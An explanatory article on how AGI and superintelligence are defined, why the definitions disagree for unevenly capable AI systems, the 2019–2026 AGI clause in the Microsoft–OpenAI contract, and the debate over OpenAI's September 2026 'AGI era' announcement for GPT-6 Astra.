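# AGI and superintelligence as thresholds, and measures of economic impact that could replace them

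## What AGI and superintelligence are said to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking or work. Superintelligence, also called ASI, is AI far more capable than people in most or all respects. Both terms name a threshold, a level of capability that AI either has or has not reached. Companies use these thresholds in contracts and announcements, forecasters estimate when AI will reach them, and lawmakers refer to them in laws and policies. Critics say the thresholds are too vague to forecast, come too early or too late to act on, and show little about how far AI has come.

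Most of the systems in question are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, and now often from images and recorded actions, and produce text, code or commands. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. As of December 2026, the best of these systems can do work that would be hard for a team of specialists, though they often need a lot of computing power to do it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives examples from 2026. AI produced a proof that solutions to one form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the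 Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Whether systems like these already count as AGI depends on the definition.

### The main definitions

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a paper of 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of that paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recount. The word caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. At first many of them expected physical skill as well: a popular test asked for a machine that could enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots went on struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and the common definitions shrank to what a person can do at a computer, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the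 Finish Line?*

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The principles that the company published in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Comparing AI with humans at paid work ties the definition to something society cares about, but the charter doesn't specify a base year or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out a problem with a similar definition, based on the share of human tasks that AI can do. People change what they work on as machines take over tasks, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800.

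Google DeepMind defines AGI without reference to the labour market. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, describe it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Genewein and colleagues add that the comparison is with the median human. To measure this, Burnell and colleagues propose dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Nobody can yet run the whole procedure, because good tests of attention, learning and social cognition are scarce.

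*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, which takes a well-educated adult as the standard and uses tests drawn from human psychometrics. On its scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Long-term memory was among the weakest areas.

François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new task differs from the old ones. He argues that a developer with unlimited training data can get a high score on almost any known task, and that such a score doesn't show how the system would cope with something new. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a set of tests that grew out of his work, treats AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. The tests are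 largely visual puzzles that people solve easily, which leaves them open to the complaint that they measure a knack for one kind of puzzle. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one.

Most writers define superintelligence loosely, but Genewein and colleagues are more specific. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify 2010 technology because experts with modern tools could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A program that excels in only one field, such as the Go player AlphaGo, does not qualify.

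### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds an office system that, without supervision, keeps accounts, drafts contracts, writes software, plans deliveries and answers customers better than the people who do these jobs. Suppose also that such jobs make up more than half of the work an economy pays for. The system's skill comes from an enormous store of examples. When a customer introduces a new procedure, the system needs thousands of worked examples to learn it, while a new employee can learn it in an afternoon. Within days, the system often forgets what it learned.

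| Definition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | It outperforms people at more than half of paid work, unsupervised |
| At least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks (Dragan and colleagues) | Probably | It does well on a wide range of tasks, but "most" has no agreed count |
| Above the human median in all ten faculties (the profile of Burnell and colleagues) | No | It falls short in learning and memory |
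| Human efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | No | It needs far more examples than a person does |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | No | It beats individual workers, not tens of thousands of experts together |

If a system learned any new procedure as fast as a person but started with no knowledge of law, accounting or programming, it would meet Chollet's definition and fail OpenAI's for at least its first few years.

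In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) did a similar exercise with real systems, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He tested the claim that these systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but definitions based on psychometric tests, efficient learning and DeepMind's earlier scale of AGI levels did not. The economic definition could not settle the claim either way without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so someone else might score some of them differently. But the disagreement between the definitions is hard to dispute, because they measure different things, and more data on the same systems would not resolve it.

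### Jagged capabilities

Real AI systems are lopsided, like the imagined office system. They do some work extremely well and other work badly, and how hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to which is which. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for this pattern in 2023, as he recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, show how to measure this unevenness. They take a model's score on a task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. On a mathematics contest, strong human entrants averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. The 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above their average, or in roughly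 the top 3%. On a set of Chollet's visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average. A model with even abilities would be about the same number of standard deviations above or below the human average on both tests. The example only illustrates the method, because two tests are too few to describe a model and the people in the mathematics comparison were experts.

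Newer models still show this pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the errors were in visual perception. The researchers picked questions on which a failure would be startling, so these rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Still, the errors came from the same generation of models that was producing new mathematics.

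Jagged progress means that AI can meet different definitions of AGI at different times. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, observes that the differences between definitions once seemed safe to ignore. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all of them at about the same date. Instead, the office system could satisfy the definition in OpenAI's charter years before any system satisfied Chollet's. In the meantime, one informed person could say that AGI had arrived while another said it was a decade away, and both would be correct by their own definitions. Toner notes that serious people were making both claims in 2025 and early 2026, and concludes that the word has outlived its usefulness.

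Morris and colleagues would keep AGI as a description of the floor of a system's abilities, the level it reaches even where it is weak, and would have observers track the peaks separately. They expect that a system with a moderate floor and high peaks in certain trades could change society long before its floor reached the human level. They also suggest that systems with uneven abilities may tend to complement workers, who fill in the weak spots, whereas a system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became cheap enough and then replace people quickly. They offer no labour-market data for this hypothesis.

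Unevenness may not last. On the same two tests, the later Gemini 3 Pro beat the human average in both, and its results were closer together. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness could be temporary but is more likely to last, and Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* for expecting extreme unevenness to continue.

### Capability, deployment and change in society

Even people who share a definition can have different events in mind when they ask for a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

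- **Capability**: a system with the given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment**: the ability is part of widely used products or ways of working, but broad effects have yet to appear.
- **Change in society**: AI begins to affect productivity, jobs, national security or international politics on a scale that people can measure.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

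The gap between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming the same for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But ChatGPT's growth shows only how fast people will try a new product. The delay with electricity came after adoption, and user counts don't show whether AI will shorten that delay.

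All the definitions in the table describe the capability stage. OpenAI's comes closest to describing deployment, because it is hard to establish that a system outperforms people at most paid work until employers have used it, but the charter does not require that anyone use the system. A company could have AGI by any of these definitions without the economy changing.

Transformative AI is a term for the final stage. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced it in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the term defines AI by its outcome, whereas AGI defines it by the technology. Some writers add a numerical threshold, such as growth in real output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the industrial-era average. People can use the definition without agreeing on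 what intelligence is, and a system with uneven abilities could satisfy it. Its drawback is that it can be confirmed only after the change has begun. It also doesn't guarantee a clear threshold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a point at which AI becomes transformative, and they recommend watching many.

### The economic terms

Output is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If an accounting office used to prepare 400 tax returns in 400 hours and now prepares 600 in the same time, its labour productivity has risen by half.

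Some of that rise may reflect spending on new computers. Growth in total factor productivity is meant to exclude this, because it is the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If a country's output grows by 3% while hours worked stay the same, and economists attribute one percentage point to additional machines and buildings, the other two points are growth in total factor productivity. This growth usually reflects better technology or better organisation.

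Diffusion is the spread of a technology into products, firms and habits after its invention. It has to follow RAND's capability stage before any change in society, and it can take months in one industry and decades in another.

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is used to predict, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Tests of what AI can do and share prices, which depend on what investors expect, are leading indicators of AI's economic effects. GDP and productivity statistics are lagging indicators. Leading indicators give people time to prepare but can raise false alarms, because AI systems that score well on tests may never do useful work and investors may be wrong.

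Anyone who has to plan around AI therefore needs to ask what they miss by checking only whether AI has crossed a threshold, what they could measure instead, and when a large effect on the economy, if there is one, should become visible.

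## The AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019 until 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies apparently dropped this condition in April 2026, even though they had billions of dollars at stake and had lawyers and several rounds of negotiation to make it workable.

### The original terms and the profit test

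Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in exchange for access to its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

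The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had the power to decide when a system met this definition. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's description of the arrangement, which excluded such a system from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. This suggests that Microsoft would have kept its licences to older models. But TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the board's decision would have ended those licences too.

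The companies renegotiated in 2023, the year Microsoft put in another $10 billion. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given investors, that the new agreement contained a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could receive. OpenAI was then a "capped-profit" company, which limited those investors' returns, and the maximum came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this sum as an addition to the charter definition, so that a system would have had to satisfy both. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, gives the figure as roughly $92 billion and the test's name as "sufficient AGI". He notes that OpenAI's systems could pass the test if someone judged them capable of earning the money, even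 if they had not earned it.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 both companies wanted new terms. OpenAI planned to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's consent. GeekWire found in court filings that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money from OpenAI's limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions. Microsoft wanted access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. Landymore, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but the company was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it signed anyway.

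On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* could not determine which definition the panel would apply. The profit test had become especially unclear, since the October announcement doesn't say whether it survived or what sum it would use. The test's original figure came from the caps on investors' returns, and the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, GeekWire reports.

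On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contract kept the same definition of AGI and the same process for deciding whether AGI has been achieved. The statement did not give the definition.

### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The percentage is 20%, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

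| Term | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who establishes that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
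| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Microsoft's Azure has exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The April announcement never mentions AGI, so readers have to infer from its wording that the clause has ended. Willison writes that "as far as I can tell" the phrase about technology progress means the clause is dead, and Ars Technica calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to it. The inference is strong for the licence and the payments, which now have fixed end dates, but weaker for the research methods, which the announcement leaves out. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which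 supports the reading that the whole clause has ended.

### Why the clause was hard to operate

A verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would have stopped its revenue share payments to Microsoft and ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, citing The Information, estimates that the new $38 billion cap on those payments could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. If so, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft about $135 billion over that period under the old terms.

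OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and had the sole power to do so. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. The panel made an unfounded declaration harder, but it left other incentives in place. Only OpenAI could start the process, and Microsoft had a strong incentive to dispute the result. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that such a threshold can create incentives to delay, to be vague about what a system can do and to let definitions drift, even when the technology hasn't changed. They also cite court filings in which Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its variants were already a form of AGI. A finding of AGI would have helped Musk in court and cost Microsoft money, but neither consequence bears on whether GPT-4 met the definition.

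The companies also had no agreed way to test a system. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, legal or ethical concerns could slow a system's use at work, which would leave little evidence to judge it by. If a system read medical scans better than radiologists do, but the law required a radiologist to read every scan, the contract's definition would not settle whether radiology counts towards "most" work.

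The two chief executives did not share a standard for AGI either. In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, but the revenue share continued. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the benchmark instead. The Decoder notes that in August 2025, two months before signing a contract that still depended on AGI, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

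Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on part of an insurer's risk from hurricanes and other disasters. Vague early versions led to long disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Later bonds relied more on triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named location. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, part of the price often depends on whether the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date. An outside body decides this under its own rules, whereas the AGI panel had no published rules and no track record.

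### Profit as a measure of AGI

The profit test looks like an attempt at this kind of trigger. Accountants can measure profit, and a company earns it only if customers pay for what its systems do. But profit also depends on prices, competition and spending on computers.

A company with an excellent coding agent and few rivals might take in $60 billion a year and spend $35 billion. With an annual profit of $25 billion, it would reach $100 billion in four years, even if its agent could only write software. A second company might sell a system that does most office work better than people do, but have several competitors with equally good systems, so that prices fall almost to the cost of running them. If it spent $198 billion of its $200 billion annual revenue, its profit would be $2 billion a year and it would need fifty years to pass the test, although its system is far more general and its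 customers benefit greatly from the low prices. If it builds more data centres, its profits may fall further while its system improves.

OpenAI was more like the second company. It was losing money when The Information reported the test, and it did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Progress in AI alone would not have brought the $100 billion within reach soon.

The threshold was a running total of profits, so even a modestly profitable company would eventually cross it by staying in business. Fletcher and Khan observe that if ordinary product income counts, the test is little more than a waiting period of perhaps ten years. They also ask whether AI would have to create new economic value itself for the profit to count. Under the reported wording, OpenAI's systems may only have had to be capable of earning the sum. If so, someone would have had to forecast prices, costs and competition,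 and the two companies, whose interests were opposed, could have argued over that forecast as easily as over the meaning of AGI.

The sum came from the cap on what investors could earn. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". According to testimony reported by GeekWire, a January 2023 Microsoft memo projected a return of $92 billion, with a 20% annual increase from 2025. Four such increases would bring the figure to about $191 billion. If the test followed the cap, the standard for AGI would double in four years for reasons unrelated to AI.

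The test made more sense as protection for investors, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could plausibly repay the early investors in full. That is reasonable in a contract, but the test measures how much value one company can keep. It is a poor measure of how much value AI creates for everyone else or how many kinds of work AI can do.

### The case for a vague trigger

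In 2019 nobody could have written a precise test with confidence. Stanford researchers cited by Reuters found that AI has since passed average human scores in visual reasoning, English comprehension and competition mathematics. If the contract had named one of those tests, Microsoft might have lost its rights to a system that few people would call AGI. Precise triggers have the same weakness in other fields. For example, a trigger based on wind speed at one weather station can miss a hurricane that wrecks a city. The vague term let the companies postpone the question until they knew more. They returned to it in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and no court had to rule on what AGI meant in their contract.

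Besides dividing money, the clause can be read as a way to keep AGI under the control of a charity, whatever commercial partners wanted. OpenAI's 2018 term sheet, quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), advised investors to think of their money as a donation, because it was "difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI. It also stated that the non-profit's board owed its duties to the non-profit alone. On this view, the board was the right judge of whether AGI had been reached. But the same non-profit controlled the business that would have saved money by declaring AGI. The clause's vagueness also caused problems even without a lawsuit over the definition. Landymore reports that OpenAI considered an antitrust complaint against Microsoft during the 2025 negotiations, in which the clause was one of the main points of conflict.

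The companies could have wanted all of the 2026 changes even if they had agreed on exactly what AGI was, so the changes don't prove that the clause ended because it was vague. OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds and already had deals with Amazon and Google, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). That share had been 20%, The Decoder reports. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a cap on its payments made its future costs easier to predict. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* concludes that access to more computing power was worth more to OpenAI than anything it could gain from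 the definition.

AGI may also remain a trigger in other deals. The Information reported that a large part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's February funding round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. After that round, however, Altman said that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI.

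## The announcement of an "AGI era" in September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, about four months after the amended agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman hedged his claim that AGI had arrived, saying "I think we're there" but leaving readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Before the launch, he suggested in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model to cross most people's AGI threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, but he told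 reporters that it had come in bits and pieces, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's official account had not used the term. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 chips would come online next, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution, because no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

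Huang had made the claim before, by a different standard. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang answered that "we've achieved AGI" and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. AInauten reports that on an Nvidia earnings call, Huang said the company had achieved AGI and then called the milestone "senseless".

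Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned one of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans it refers to, what the systems are supposed to be smarter at, and which tools each side may use.

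Other specialists thought the announcement came late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, compares this view with that of Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. They disagree much more about what "general" means than about what Astra can do.

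### Astra's results on proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with proposed tests for AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. For two of the older tests, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

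The most detailed independent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score for each of two harnesses (the software that connects the model to the games). Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in the second harness, which also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. There it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on that measure.

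ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard harness.

| Proposed test | What a system has to do | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a human in conversation | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
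| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Complete at least eight | None completed by any AI at launch, as far as Marcus knew |
| GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economic work | Produce work of professional quality | OpenAI published no result |

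Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up their ten tasks for a bet at the end of 2024. In a forum discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus remarked that no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Hardly any well-educated adult could write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which is one of the tasks, and Forrester complains that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI.

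The missing GDPval result matters more, because that benchmark comes closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. EconoTimes (2026) still listed no score at the end of October. Astra's published results are strong on learning unfamiliar rules but leave its ability to do paid work unclear. The office system imagined earlier was good at paid work but weak at learning unfamiliar rules.

Astra's results on other benchmarks were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this was the lowest score among the models compared, and that Astra ranked fourth on an index combining many tests, behind three of Anthropic's Claude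 models. If Astra crossed the AGI threshold because of its general ability, those three models presumably crossed it too, and two of them were released earlier without anyone announcing an AGI era.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations within days of the launch. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

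### "AGI is not a milestone"

People had made similar claims about an earlier OpenAI model, o3, in the spring of 2025. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded that May with an essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that if AGI were as momentous as its builders believe, nobody should have to debate whether it has arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a true milestone because an explosion left no doubt that it had reached its goal, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They see no level of capability with special significance, so there would be no milestone to observe. They also expect little immediate effect, because companies first have to develop products,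 train workers and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this process of diffusion will take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea that AGI would be the point at which people lose control of AI. They distinguish capability, what a system can do correctly, from power, what its surroundings allow it to change. A model may be capable of running a chemistry experiment, but it has no power over a laboratory until someone connects it to one. People can therefore limit an AI system's power however capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI would soon improve itself into superintelligence, though they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. Definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could meet them while still far from improving itself, or improve itself without meeting them.

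They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- **By impact**, like the definition in OpenAI's charter. They find this kind potentially very useful, but it describes the state of the world as much as the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. No laboratory test can settle such questions, and by the time AI has spread widely enough to answer them, the answer no longer helps anyone prepare.
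- **By internals**, such as whether a system understands cause and effect or plans as people do. Researchers can't observe this directly and fall back on behaviour, as Turing did, and developers then build systems that pass the test without the quality it was meant to detect. This kind is also too strict for anyone interested in effects, because a lopsided system can transform an industry long before it is fully humanlike.
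- **By behaviour**, usually scores on benchmarks. Developers can optimise for a benchmark and produce a system that beats it but isn't much use at work.

The authors conclude that a declaration of AGI, under any definition, calls for no action. It does not help other businesses plan or help governments decide what rules or safeguards they need. Whether a system was transformative will be clear only in retrospect, because that depends on what people do with it after its release.

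The essay's conclusion was too sweeping when it was published. In May 2025, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could still have taken away some of Microsoft's rights, with very large implications for Microsoft. But that was because the two companies had written the term into a contract, and it doesn't show that AGI marks a real change in what AI can do. The essay's argument about definitions also doesn't fully support its title. It shows that existing definitions are poor guides to impact, but leaves open whether some particular ability, such as automating AI research, might mark a sharp change.

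### What people did about the announcement

Coverage in Axios, Fortune and The Next Web the week Astra launched describes no government or regulator acting on the word AGI. US officials had examined Astra before its release under a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give agencies early access to models for up to 30 days and expressly authorises no licensing or approval. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, and The Next Web lists the triggers as insufficient documentation or an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. None of these steps depends on whether anyone calls a model AGI.

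OpenAI did restrict Astra, but for a different reason. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and blocked the most advanced hacking abilities for ordinary customers. The threshold that led to these restrictions was for one dangerous ability, and company policy already linked it to precautions.

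On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that investors were buying the companies most exposed to OpenAI because Astra had put it back in the lead. If so, they were responding to a better product. The economist Basil Halperin would instead look at inflation-adjusted interest rates, which should rise if people expect much faster growth, but Astra had barely moved them.

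These reactions fit what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but this was a weak test. Brockman gave a personal opinion and OpenAI made no formal declaration, so there was little to act on. Slower responses, such as changes in company strategy or law, wouldn't appear within the first two weeks. A formal declaration might matter to Amazon, whose investment in OpenAI may depend partly on AGI. GeekWire reports that the milestone that could oblige Amazon to invest another $35 billion is redacted in Amazon's public filing.

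### Remarks that events have overtaken

Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial. In OpenAI's launch video, Astra booked a tennis court and searched for food while it formatted a legal contract and built a game. Forlini calls a similar demonstration seamless but staged, so the videos don't show how often Astra succeeds. Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that it can do much of this kind of work but still fails fairly often.

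They also described learning on the fly as an open research problem. Part of that remark is now out of date, because Astra learned new games with fewer actions than most people needed. But they also made the more specific point that a model's experience with one user does not change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so the next user has to explain everything again. Agents now partly get around this by writing notes to themselves. Brockman told Stratechery that this method had gone further than seemed reasonable. He considers where a system keeps its memories a detail, though someone who defines AGI by a system's internal workings would disagree.

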